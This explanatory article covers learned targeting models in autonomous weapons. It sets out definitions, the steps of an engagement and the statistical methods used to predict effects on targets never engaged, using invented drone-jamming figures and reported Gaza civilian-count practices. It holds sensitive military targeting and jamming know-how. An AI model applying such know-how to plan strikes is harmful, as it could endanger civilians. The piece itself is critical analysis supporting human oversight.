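# Learned targeting models in autonomous weapons: acting on targets never engaged, and human oversight

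## What a learned targeting model does and what makes a target unfamiliar

A learned targeting model is a statistical model, fitted to data from past engagements, trials or simulations, that a military system uses to recognise targets, to predict what an action will do to them, or both. Such models run in software that advises people on what to attack, and in weapons that find and strike targets on their own. Problems arise when the sensor detects an object for which the data contain no outcome, because nobody has engaged it before and recorded what happened. The model still returns a prediction, because a fitted model gives an output for any input in the right format, whether or not its data are relevant.

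Weapons that engage targets without a person choosing each one are much older than machine learning. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, entered service in 1980 and searches, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that forces have so far used such systems mostly against missiles, aircraft and similar military objects, in places with few civilians. Machine learning widens the range of things a weapon can be set to look for, which raises the chance that it will meet something new.

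### One engagement, step by step

Military doctrine treats targeting as a long process, most of which happens far from the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several national doctrines into four phases: setting goals, listing targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon operates in the third phase.

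Suppose a commander sends an uncrewed aircraft to look for one type of armoured vehicle inside a marked area. The aircraft first detects an object when its sensors register a shape or heat source that stands out from the ground. A recognition model then identifies the object by assigning it a label and a score based on the sensor data. To select a target, the system compares the label and score with the description it was given, drops whatever does not fit and, if several objects remain, ranks them. Sari describes selection as the repeated narrowing of a pool of candidates. On that account, the commander did a good part of the selecting before take-off by naming the vehicle type and the area.

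If the aircraft can do more than one thing, it now has to choose an action, using an effect model. The model takes a description of the target and a possible action, and outputs the probability of some result, such as the vehicle stopping. In an invented example, the model gives 0.7 for one action and 0.4 for another, and the system weighs those figures against the likely harm to anything nearby. The aircraft then engages, which means that it applies force. Finally, a person or a program uses whatever the sensors show afterwards to judge what the action achieved. This step is called damage assessment, and its result can be added to the data as a new record.

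If the recognition model misclassifies a bus as a troop carrier, the weapon may attack the wrong object. If the effect model is wrong, the weapon may attack the right object with an unexpected result. The vehicle may drive on and draw a second strike, or the attack may cause far more destruction around it than anyone expected. Recognition errors also tend to cause effect errors, because the effect model usually works from the recognition model's label.

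Many existing weapons have no separate effect model. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares the radar emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures and attacks when one matches. It has only one possible action, so its designers settled the question of effect for the whole class of target. An explicit effect model becomes useful once a system has to choose between actions or decide whether a first attempt was enough.

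### Where predictions of effect come from

For most of their history, these predictions have come from physical tests and engineering. In the United States, the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness was chartered in 1968 to give the military one shared source of information on the effects of its non-nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) describes the group's work in *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*. The group's manuals, now mostly software, combine data on the weapon, its accuracy and the target's vulnerability. Some of the data come from live tests on components and structures. Engineering models extend the results to untested cases, and a separate effort collects records of real strikes, which analysts use to check the tools.

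Even a programme of that size has gaps. The office reports continuing work on ships missing from the group's inventory. For laser weapons, it describes a tool that specialists use to build stand-in vulnerability data from existing assessments. Stand-ins are an old and respectable way to handle a target without data. A specialist decides that the new target resembles a known one in the respects that matter, and can be asked to explain that decision.

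A learned effect model does something similar by calculation. Each line of its data describes a target, an action and an outcome. The fitting procedure finds a function that predicts the outcome from the target and the action, and this function can then estimate the outcome for a target that isn't in the data. A common technique, partial pooling, weighs a target's own record against the average of similar targets. The calculation is quick and can combine more evidence than any specialist could hold in mind. But fitted numbers now determine which resemblances matter, and the person relying on the estimate may never learn which earlier targets it depends on.

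It is hard to establish from open sources how far armed forces have adopted weapons that learn effects and choose their own actions accordingly. The learned tools that Sari describes mainly detect, classify, track and cross-check. They include Project Maven, the US programme that applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, likewise list visual recognition of weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft among the central uses of machine learning in military decision-making. Learned recognition is well documented, but there is much less evidence of fielded weapons that learn effects and act on what they learn.

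### Weapons that select and software that advises

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon system. The most widely used definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes these systems as weapons that, once activated, "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Sensor readings trigger a strike when they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC concludes that the user therefore cannot determine in advance whom or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

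The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a United Nations expert group, dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target. This wording largely overlaps with the ICRC's, but the ICRC includes mines, which go off in response to whatever touches or approaches them. Sari reports that most participants in the UN talks leave mines out, partly because another agreement already covers them.

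The expert group kept revising its text and adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations. Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that the new characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. It covers a system that determines which targets to attack when personnel have named only a class, but not one sent against a specific group that personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The states' review conference in November then agreed to two more years of work without committing to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

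The chair's distinction between a group and a class matters a good deal for unfamiliar targets. People who pick out a particular formation have had the chance to ask what is in it, while those who name a class accept its future members unseen. Neither formula mentions effects or learning. A weapon qualifies because of who picks the target, however well anyone can predict its effects, and it need not contain any AI.

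Decision-support systems are programs that help people decide but, unlike autonomous weapons, apply no force themselves. Blanchard and Bruun sort the systems' output into describing (flagging a vehicle in an image), predicting (forecasting where a unit will move) and recommending (proposing a course of action). A false identification in an autonomous weapon can lead straight to a strike, whereas in a decision-support system it does harm only if somebody acts on it. This difference can narrow in practice, as Blanchard and Bruun warn that a user who relies too heavily on the software may become a passive approver. A learned targeting model can be used in either kind of system and has the same weaknesses in both.

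People in the field often describe the human role by its position relative to a loop, the cycle from detection to attack. A person in the loop must approve each attack. With a person on the loop, the system attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it, as with most ship-defence guns. Out of the loop means that nobody can step in after activation, or that nobody is watching. Decision support keeps a person in the loop by definition. Autonomous weapons can have someone on the loop or out of it, and the ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all of today's in real time. The position can also change during a mission. Wood and colleagues discuss weapons that use AI to finish an attack after losing contact with their operators, so a person in the loop at launch is out of it by the time of the strike.

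### Three grades of unfamiliarity

A target is unfamiliar when the system has no outcome data for it, and targets can be unfamiliar to different degrees.

The least unfamiliar kind of new target is a new example of a known type. The uncrewed aircraft has never encountered this particular vehicle, but its data include many others of the same make. Its predictions can still be wrong because vehicles of one make differ in age, repair, load and added protection, and so may respond differently to the same action. Statisticians call these differences in response heterogeneity. Data on the type are still evidence about the individual vehicle, and testers can measure how much individuals vary.

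A new type that shares features with known ones, such as a recently introduced vehicle with the weight and outline of an older model, is a harder case. The accuracy of the prediction depends on whether the shared features are the ones that govern the response. Two vehicles may look alike to a camera but be built differently inside. The existing data cannot be used to check whether the shared features are the relevant ones, because they do not include the new type.

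The last grade is an object outside every category that the designers provided, such as a combine harvester in front of a recognition model trained on tanks, trucks and missile launchers. Many models do not report that nothing fits, because of how they calculate percentages. A standard recognition model gives each category a raw score, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the harvester matches every category badly, with scores of −3, −4 and −5, the percentages are the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. An operator therefore could not tell from the percentages whether the object matched a category fairly well or very badly.

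Designers can have the system abstain when every raw score is low, meaning it declines to act or passes the decision to a person. This helps only with unfamiliar objects that score low, and some score high by accident.

An object can also be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other. Pictures of a common military vehicle are plentiful, so a recognition model may label it correctly almost every time, while the effect model's training data include no engagements of that vehicle. A high recognition score is then no evidence that the predicted effect is accurate. Surroundings can be unfamiliar too, so a model that recognises a vehicle in summer fields may fail to recognise it in snow or smoke. Researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift.

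### Models that stay fixed and models that keep learning

So far, the model has stayed the same while the targets and conditions it meets have changed. Engineers call such a model static, or frozen, because its training ends before deployment and the values it learned do not change afterwards. A frozen model can be badly wrong about a new target, but it will make the same error whenever it gets the same input, so testers have a repeatable error to find.

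A continually learning model keeps updating from what it encounters in the field. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, writes that developers can expose a static system to known scenarios and measure its weaknesses before anyone relies on it, but approval of a system that adapts applies to a version that may no longer exist. An enemy can also use camouflage and deception to feed the system misleading experience. If the system's damage assessment wrongly concludes that an attack on a new kind of target succeeded, the system learns from the mistake as though it were a fact, and its next prediction for that kind of target will be more confident but no more accurate.

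The December 2025 UN text asks states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The ICRC goes further and warns that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature. This is mostly a concern about the future. Areej cites two attacks in Ukraine in 2026 that reportedly involved drones operating without human control, but says that in neither did a weapon adapt to battlefield data. As a middle course, developers can retrain a model between missions and release a new frozen version, which then needs testing again.

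Freezing the model does not remove the problem of unfamiliar targets. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon sets a class of target, an area and a period of time. If the class is narrow, such as a single vehicle type, the commander has knowingly accepted new examples of that type. A broader class, such as "armoured vehicles", includes types that nobody has tested. The harvester belongs to no authorised class, so the system would treat it as a target only by misrecognising it. In each case the model's output, based on data about other things, stands in for the missing judgement about the object, when the commander may be unable to see it or stop the attack. This raises the question of what the person who activated the system has decided when it acts on a target for which it has no data.

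## How a model predicts effects on a target it has never engaged

An effect model with no outcomes for a target must use outcomes from other targets. Three established methods do this. Regression relates past outcomes to features a sensor can observe, such as size or speed, and uses that relationship to predict the outcome for the new target. Partial pooling starts from a group's average and adjusts the estimate as results for the particular target come in. Table-filling arranges known results by action and target and infers the missing entries from the pattern in the others. Each method makes a different assumption about how the new target resembles the old ones. All the numbers about drones below are invented.

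### Why armed forces predict from other targets

Testers prefer to measure effects directly, but often they can't. Live tests take time and money, and *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (Sieck and Kolsti, 2023) gives this as the reason small samples are common in US defence testing. Testers also need an example of the target, and they can seldom buy an opponent's newest equipment. What analysts learn about one variant goes out of date when the next one appears. As a result, a force tends to have the least data on the targets it most wants to know about.

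Speed is another reason. Physics simulations can fill some of the gaps, but a single run may take a day. In *Vulnerability assessment of ground vehicle systems enabled with Active Protection Systems (APS)*, Kulkarni, Babu and colleagues set out to train a model on simulation results so that it could answer in a fraction of a second. They wanted it for comparing vehicle designs, where a slow answer only adds expense, but during an engagement a slow answer is useless. Thornton and Buehrer (2022), in *Linear Jamming Bandits*, apply results from one action to similar ones, both for speed and because a jammer rarely knows the other side's signals in advance.

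Human experts also reason from similar cases, as the makers of stand-in data for laser weapons do, or a mechanic who has never seen a particular engine but has repaired its predecessor. *Case-Based Reasoning for Summarizing Simulation Results* (Rowe and Knight, 2019), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a program that does the same. It stored results from a simulated naval battle with missiles and used them to estimate what the simulation would produce under new settings. The estimates were accurate, but they were checked against the simulation itself, so they provide little evidence about real ships.

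### Regression on observable features

Suppose an operator has tried to jam the radio links of several hundred drones and has noted each time whether the link failed. The records also give the year in which each drone was built, from 2018 to 2022. Regression finds the formula that best fits these records. Say it comes out as

success rate = 0.95 − 0.05 × (years after 2018)

The formula gives 0.80 for a drone from 2021. For a new type built in 2023, which nobody has ever tried to jam, it gives 0.70. Real models use many more features, and a neural network replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, but they predict effects on a new target from old ones in the same way.

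Two drones from 2023 with quite different radios both get 0.70, because the formula contains only the year. Regression also assumes that the relationship continues beyond the range of the data. For a drone built in 2038, the formula gives −0.05, which isn't a probability. Statisticians usually avoid this by fitting a curve that stays between 0 and 1. There is still no evidence to support the prediction for 2038, though, and a figure like 0.03 is harder to recognize as unreliable than a negative one.

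In *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, Gelman (2004) tested how much features help when there are no data on the thing being predicted. He used measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, from 919 houses in the 85 counties of Minnesota. He removed one county at a time, refitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing county's average. A model that gave every county the same baseline had a typical error of 0.50 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.65. A model that also used the uranium content of the county's soil had a typical error of 0.40, or a factor of about 1.5. A model fitted separately to each county's houses could not make a prediction for a county with no measurements.

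So one good feature removed only a fifth of the error. The same analysis also illustrates that a predictive feature need not be a cause. Gelman found that, other things being equal, counties with more basements tended to have lower baseline radon, although within a county houses with basements had about twice as much radon as those without. He treats the share of basements as a proxy for something unmeasured, such as soil type, and not as a cause of lower radon.

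A proxy predicts well as long as it stays correlated with the real cause. In the drone example, the year may matter only because newer drones carry newer radios. If the manufacturer puts a new radio into an old airframe, the prediction stays the same but the drone's response to jamming changes. An opponent who keeps losing drones to jamming has good reason to change the radio, whereas Minnesota's soil does not change in response to being surveyed.

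### Partial pooling across a group

Now suppose the operator has met one particular drone before and tried to jam it five times, with one success. Its own record is 20 percent. Over all drones in the data, the average is 72 percent. Five tries are too few to trust alone, and the average ignores them. Partial pooling mixes the two:

estimate = *w* × (the target's own mean) + (1 − *w*) × (the population mean)

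where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *s*/*t*)

Here *n* is the number of engagements with this target. The average variance within targets, *s*, measures how much results vary when the same action is repeated on the same target. The variance between targets, *t*, measures how much their true success rates differ. The ratio *s*/*t* is the number of engagements at which the target's own record and the population average count equally.

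For example, if jamming succeeds with probability 0.9 on 70 percent of drones and 0.3 on the other 30 percent, the population mean is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

An outcome that happens with probability *p* has variance *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the vulnerable drones and 0.21 for the resistant ones. Weighting these variances by each group's share gives *s* = 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.126. The vulnerable drones are 0.18 above the mean and the resistant ones 0.42 below it, so *t* = 0.7 × 0.18² + 0.3 × 0.42² = 0.0756. The ratio *s*/*t* is about 1.67.

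After five tries, *w* = 5 / (5 + 1.67) = 0.75, and the estimate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.33. The drone almost certainly belongs to the resistant kind, and the estimate has moved most of the way to the value for that kind. If the operator had tried only once and failed, *w* would be 0.375 and the estimate 0.45.

With no tries, *n* is 0, so *w* is 0 and the estimate is 0.72. That is the correct average for the population, but no drone has that rate, because each drone's true rate is either 0.9 or 0.3.

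The weight depends heavily on how much the drones differ. In a second population, half the drones have a rate of 0.76 and half 0.68. The mean is again 0.72, but *s* is 0.2, *t* is only 0.0016, and *s*/*t* is 125. Five tries with one success then give a weight of about 0.04 and an estimate of 0.70. In a population this uniform, one success in five is probably bad luck. For a drone that nobody has tried to jam, the estimate is 0.72 in both populations. That is close to the true rate of every drone in the second population, but of none in the first.

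An analyst therefore needs to know *t*, which can be hard to determine. If the operator tries each drone only once, both populations show 72 successes in every hundred tries, and the analyst can tell them apart only if some recorded feature differs between them. Repeated tries on the same drones would reveal the difference. Jamming allows repeated tries, but an action that destroys its target does not, so differences between individuals of one type can stay hidden no matter how many engagements the data contains.

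The formula is old, and insurers use it to set premiums for customers with short claims histories. *Multilevel Models* (Rocke, 2017) shows the same pull towards the overall average in the radon data. The average across all counties, on the logarithmic scale, is 1.225. Lac qui Parle County averages 2.599, but that is based on just two measurements. Its partially pooled estimate is 1.610, a little more than a quarter of the way from the overall average to the county's own.

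Partial pooling assumes that the target is a random draw from the population used to compute the average. This is plausible for another drone off the same production line, but much less so for one that an opponent introduced because jamming had worked so well on the previous ones.

In practice, analysts combine pooling with regression. Gelman's model pulls each county's estimate towards the value predicted from its uranium reading, and a county without radon measurements gets that value. Analysts can also nest the groups, so that a new drone of a known type starts from the average for that type, and a new type starts from the average over all types, which is usually a much vaguer guide. An object outside every category should get no average, but one mislabelled as a drone gets the drones' average.

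### Filling gaps in a table of actions and targets

Pooling as described so far covers only one action. A force with several possible actions can arrange its results in a table, with a row for each type of target and a column for each action. Many cells will be empty. The invented table below shows a success rate where someone has tried the action and a question mark where no one has.

| Target type | Action A | Action B | Action C |
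|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | ? |
| 4 | ? | 0.1 | ? |
| 5 | ? | ? | ? |

In the complete rows, action A succeeds twice as often as B, and C succeeds 1.5 times as often as B. If types 3 and 4 follow this pattern, type 3's missing entry is 0.45, and from type 4's one known result we can calculate 0.2 for A and 0.15 for C. Statisticians call this method matrix completion. Film and shopping sites use the same idea to predict how a customer would rate something from ratings that the customer and others have already given.

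Real tables are noisier, and one ratio per column rarely describes them. The usual method gives each target and each action a short list of hidden scores, chosen so that multiplying a target's scores by an action's scores and adding the products matches the known cells as closely as possible. The same calculation then fills the empty cells. The method assumes that a few underlying factors explain most of the table. The example has one factor, a general susceptibility that differs between types. If a type resisted A but was unusually susceptible to C, the filled-in value for C would be wrong, and nothing in the row would reveal the error.

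The assumption about why cells are empty is easier to overlook. A cell may be blank because nobody ran the test, or because experienced people expected the action to fail and never tried it. In the second case, the known cells are mostly promising combinations, and a table completed from them will look too favourable. Records from actual operations are likely to have this bias, since operators choose actions they expect to work.

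Table-filling cannot predict effects on Type 5 by itself, because the Type 5 row has no entry. The pattern gives the ratios between the actions' effects but not their level. The software has to fall back on the column averages, which gives the population average again, or on observable features, which means using regression. Table-filling is useful only when someone has already tried at least one action on the target.

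### Pooling in military testing

Armed forces already have experience with partial pooling, mostly from testing how reliable their own equipment is. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues applied it to the Stryker, a family of wheeled armoured vehicles in the US Army, to estimate how far each version drives, on average, between breakdowns serious enough to end a mission. The Army requires 1,000 miles.

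The standard method divides miles driven by the number of breakdowns. In realistic testing with ordinary soldiers in 2003, the medical evacuation version drove 1,967 miles without a breakdown, and there were no data on it from the earlier development tests. With no breakdowns to divide by, the method could give only a lower bound of 657 miles per breakdown.

The team instead assumed that the typical distances between breakdowns for the eight versions, which share a chassis, come from a common distribution. They estimated that distribution from all the vehicles together and got 2,529 miles for the medical version, a figure they describe as driven by the information on the other seven. The true value has a 95 percent probability under the model of being between 751 and 7,245 miles, so the vehicle may or may not meet the requirement. The range is narrower for the infantry carrier, which had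 35 breakdowns in about 30,000 miles, at 864 to 1,960 miles.

Pooling also lowered an estimate that looked too good. The commander's version had one breakdown in 8,494 miles, so the standard method gives an estimate of 8,494 miles between breakdowns, although no single vehicle of that version drove more than about 2,000. The pooled estimate is 2,664. The model also estimated how much worse the vehicles did in realistic tests than in development tests. The best estimate was a factor of 0.83, with a range from 0.53 to 1.26. Data can still be pooled when test conditions differ if they cover both sets of conditions, but even then the team couldn't rule out that there was no difference.

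*Bayesian Hierarchical Models for Common Components Across Multiple System Configurations* (Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues, 2015) modelled 26 kinds of failure, rather than overall vehicle failure, in eight prototypes of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, the US replacement for the Humvee. Where the vehicles shared a component, the model used one failure rate for all of them. For other kinds of failure, it gave each vehicle its own rate, drawn from a common distribution. An engineer would treat a new variant similarly, expecting the same brakes to fail about as often as before and withholding judgement on the parts that had changed.

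Official advice has long favoured such methods. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, count three studies in which the US National Academies urged the Pentagon to use data from all test periods, published in 1998, 2004 and 2015. Nearly every published analysis of a major weapon system's reliability still used data from only the last period. The usual reason was that this period tested the most representative version of the system, which is reasonable because a few results on that version can be more informative than many on a similar one.

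Another objection is that the estimate depends on the starting assumption, which statisticians call the prior. The National Academies' *Linking Information Across the Acquisition Process* illustrates this with a hypothetical weapon that hits 7 out of 10 targets in a test. If engineers expected a hit rate of about 85 percent beforehand, combining that expectation with the test result gives an estimate of 73 percent. If the analyst treats every hit rate as equally likely beforehand, the estimate is 67 percent. The choice of prior could decide whether a programme survives, and the losing side could call it biased. The National Academies recommend documenting the judgement behind the prior and varying it to show whether the conclusion holds. Sieck and Kolsti add that experts should fix the prior before they see the test results.

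These checks work because test results can be compared with the prior. A target that has never been engaged has no such results, so its estimate comes entirely from the prior and changes by the same amount when the prior changes.

It is also unclear how far the experience with breakdowns carries over to effects on targets. The National Research Council's *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation and Methods of Combining Test Information* (2004) argues strongly for combining data but warns that the techniques are sensitive to their assumptions and that analysts have to validate the models. Its chapter *Combining Information in Practice* points out that with small data sets the usual checks for differences between groups tend to miss all but large ones, so analysts may pool groups that should be kept separate.

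Some measurements, such as whether a vehicle fits into a transport aircraft, do not depend on the tactical situation, and the panel counts results from training, development tests and field use as evidence for them. Effectiveness and survivability usually do depend on the situation, and the panel says that data on them from training missions are hard to combine with data from operational tests. It expects analysts to need specialised models and simulation to assess them.

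An effect model can't easily make predictions by averaging past engagements, because what an action does to a target depends on the distance, the weather, the ground and what the crew is doing at the time. The engagements averaged would have to involve similar targets in similar situations, and each extra condition leaves fewer of them.

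## The error from treating an unfamiliar target as an average one

In the previous section's invented example, a model with no outcomes for a drone and no feature to set it apart predicted that jamming would work with the population average probability, 0.72. That figure is wrong for every drone, since jamming works with probability 0.9 on 70 percent of them and 0.3 on the others. The size of the error depends on how much the drones differ.

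### The size of the error

Let *p* be the true success rate for a particular drone, *m* the mean over the population and *c* the model's prediction. The error, *p* − *c*, is positive for some drones and negative for others, so statisticians square it before averaging. It helps to split the error in two first:

*p* − *c* = (*p* − *m*) + (*m* − *c*)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (*p* − *m*)² + 2(*p* − *m*)(*m* − *c*) + (*m* − *c*)². Now average over all the drones that might turn up. The first term becomes *t*, the variance between targets. The middle term disappears, because the drones above the mean and those below it cancel out. The last term is the same for every drone and stays as it is. That leaves

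mean squared error = *t* + (*m* − *c*)²

If the model predicts the mean, *c* equals *m* and the error is *t*. Any other single number gives a larger error, so the average is a sensible choice when there is no other information. But more records on other drones can't bring the error below *t*, because they make the estimate of the average more precise without reducing the distance between the average and the individual drone.

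In the 70/30 population, *t* is 0.0756. Its square root, 0.275, is the typical error on the scale of probabilities.

Features that a sensor can observe lower the error. If they explain a share *R*² of the variance between targets, the squared error falls to *t*(1 − *R*²). The typical error is the square root of this, so it falls more slowly. Gelman's soil measurements cut the typical error in the radon data from 0.50 to 0.40, which corresponds to an *R*² of 0.36. Features with the same *R*² would reduce the typical error for the drones from 0.275 to 0.22. Halving the typical error would require an *R*² of 0.75.

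Developers can estimate *R*² only from targets they have data on, and the reduction in error it implies is real only if the relationship holds for the new target. When the relationship fails, as in the previous section's example of a new radio in an old airframe, using a feature can produce a larger error than ignoring it. If the airframe had separated the two kinds of drone perfectly in the records, the model would predict 0.9 for a drone whose true rate is now 0.3. That is an error of 0.6, against 0.42 for a model that ignored the airframe and predicted the average.

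The population can also change while each kind of drone stays the same. If the opponent buys more of the resistant kind, so that the mix becomes 50/50, the true mean is 0.6, but the model still predicts 0.72. Every drone is 0.3 from the true mean, so *t* is 0.09, and the outdated average adds 0.12². The squared error is 0.09 + 0.0144 = 0.104, and the typical error is 0.32.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that looks for a subgroup on which a model has become much worse, then separates the effect of a change in the mix of cases from that of a change in the relationship between features and outcomes. This distinction would help a force that meets a new drone, but the force can't measure a decline in accuracy without outcomes from the new conditions, which it doesn't have.

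### Choosing the wrong action

A wrong probability does harm only if it changes the decision. Suppose the operator has a second way to stop a drone, which works with probability 0.65 on either kind of drone. Jamming works with probability 0.72 on average, so a system that uses only the averages always jams. For the 30 percent of drones that resist jamming, the second method is more than twice as likely to work as jamming.

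If the operator could tell the two kinds apart, jamming the vulnerable drones and using the second action on the rest would succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.825. An operator who can't tell them apart and jams every drone would have 10.5 fewer successes per hundred drones, all of them lost on the resistant drones. A trial comparing the two actions would correctly find that jamming is better on average.

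Medical statisticians face the same problem, since a treatment that helps most patients can harm some. They measure it with the fraction negatively affected, the probability that an intervention worsens an individual's outcome (*Path-specific harm decomposition*, 2026). Kallus explains in *What's the Harm?* (2022) that a change whose average effect is zero can still hurt a sizeable group. Even experimental data can only put limits on the size of that group, because an experimenter sees each patient's outcome under one treatment and never under the other.

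For the drones, the corresponding number is the share that jamming fails to stop and the second action would have stopped. Given only the two averages, this share could be anywhere from 0 to 28 percent. It is 0 if the second action works only on drones that jamming would also stop, and 28 if it would have stopped every drone that jamming fails to stop. Knowing each drone's type narrows the range to between 10.5 and 26.5 percent. So even with unlimited trials and a perfect recognition model, an analyst could not say exactly how often the system picked the wrong action.

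### Errors that come together

Errors on different targets often cancel out, so a commander who cares about the total may reasonably ignore them. Whether they cancel depends on how the unfamiliar targets arrive.

Suppose ten unfamiliar drones appear, each drawn independently from the 70/30 mix. The system's expected number of successes is 7.2. The variance is 10 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 2.016, so the standard deviation is 1.42. Between about 6 and 9 successes is typical, and three or fewer would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such groups.

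If the ten drones are all of one new type, and nobody knows which kind it is, the expected number stopped is still 7.2. Chance within a type adds a variance of 10 × 0.126 = 1.26, where 0.126 is the average variance within targets. Uncertainty about the type applies to all ten drones at once, so it adds 10² × 0.0756 = 7.56. The total variance is 8.82, and the standard deviation is 2.97. The system will stop about nine drones or about three, with roughly a one in five chance of stopping three or fewer.

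The contrast grows with more drones. For a hundred independent drones, the success rate would typically be within 4.5 percentage points of the prediction. For a hundred drones of one unknown type, the typical error is still almost 28 points, because averaging reduces only the effect of luck, not the uncertainty about the type.

The second case seems closer to what armed forces would face. An opponent introduces a new model of equipment in large numbers, and a force that runs the same software on many weapons repeats the same misjudgement with each one. Human crews also have blind spots, but these differ between crews, and a crew that sees three failures in a row may suspect that something is wrong.

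### People nearby

An effect model may also have to predict harm to bystanders, and here the average can be even further from any real case. If nine of ten buildings are empty and the tenth holds 20 people, the average is two people per building, which is wrong for all ten. Predicting two for every building gives a root-mean-square error of six people.

Suppose a rule allows a strike only if the model expects no more than five bystanders. Every building passes, including the one with 20 people inside. If the force struck all ten, the predicted total of 20 would be exactly right, so checking totals would not reveal the error. But the legal test of proportionality applies to each attack. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* describes the same limit on casualty ratios for a whole conflict, because legal evaluation has to examine specific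 engagements.

The Israeli army has used an average in this way in Gaza. According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, the army divided the territory into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of each sector's residents had left. Intelligence officers then assumed that people had left every building at that rate. If half the sector had gone, a building that used to house ten people counted as housing five. Israel Hayom (2024), summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that such models replaced the detailed surveillance used in earlier campaigns. The calculation is much cruder than a learned model, but it also treats a building that nobody has looked at as an average one. Just Security points out that people in a war tend to crowd together, which makes the average a poor guide to any one house.

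The errors were also correlated, because a wrong rate for a sector lowers the count for every house in it. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them* cites two intelligence sources who noticed the problem in May 2025. The army's tables listed a whole area of Khan Younis as having at most 20 percent of its residents left, so a house of ten counted as two. One source said the area clearly had not emptied. If everyone had stayed, each house would have held five times the recorded number. The magazine also reports a strike on a school that killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there.

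These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, and several of those sources blamed the deaths on permissive rules about civilian harm rather than faulty arithmetic. The Forward reported that the army told the New York Times it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful means and methods.

### Why good average accuracy hides the error

The usual way to check a model is to compare its predictions with outcomes and average the errors. For the drones, the outcome is a success or a failure, so luck adds to the error. *Gradient Boosted Mixed Models* (2025) gives the general rule that, for a group with no earlier outcomes, the prediction's variance includes both the random variation within groups and the unobserved difference between groups. In the 70/30 population, the variance is 0.126 + 0.0756 = 0.2016.

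In the previous section's nearly uniform population, with rates of 0.76 and 0.68, the sum is 0.2 + 0.0016, which is again 0.2016. If testers have one result per drone, a model that always predicts 0.72 gets the same score in both populations, though its typical error on the true rate is 0.04 in this one and 0.275 in the other. The model is also perfectly calibrated in both, since 72 percent of attempts succeed.

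Repeated tries on the same drone would reveal the difference. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that, however many units are observed, one outcome per unit reveals only the average rate. A second outcome per unit also reveals the variance, and each further one adds the next higher moment of the distribution of rates. With two tries per drone, jamming would work both times on 59 percent of the drones in the 70/30 population and on 52 percent in the uniform one.

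If a drone has six recorded tries and testers hide one, the model can use the other five to predict it. Its typical error on the drone's true rate is then 0.14, half of what it would be for a drone with no record, so the test understates the error for drones never engaged. In *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish between predicting a new observation in a known group and predicting an entirely new group. To measure how well a model predicts new groups, they recommend removing one whole group at a time, as Gelman did with the counties. Refitting the model for each group is slow, and they found that common shortcuts often give unreliable answers. One of the methods they compared is least reliable when the removed group differs considerably from the others, which is when a tester would most want an accurate estimate.

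#### Guarantees for the population and for the individual

Developers sometimes attach a guarantee to a model's predictions using conformal prediction, a popular method that works with any model. Suppose a model predicts how many seconds jamming will interrupt a drone's radio link. The developers hold back 99 records and measure how far the model's prediction misses on each. They then give every new prediction a range that extends above and below it by the 90th-smallest miss. If new drones come from the same population as the held-back ones, the true value will fall inside the range at least 90 percent of the time.

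That promise holds on average across the population. A 90 percent promise can always hold for nine-tenths of targets and never for the rest, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients overall but for no patient under 25. Each patient would prefer a promise that holds for people like them.

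Earlier work had established that no method can give such a guarantee for every individual without assumptions about the data. When features vary continuously, any method that did would have to give infinitely wide ranges on average. Barber and colleagues therefore asked for a weaker guarantee, one of 90 percent for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

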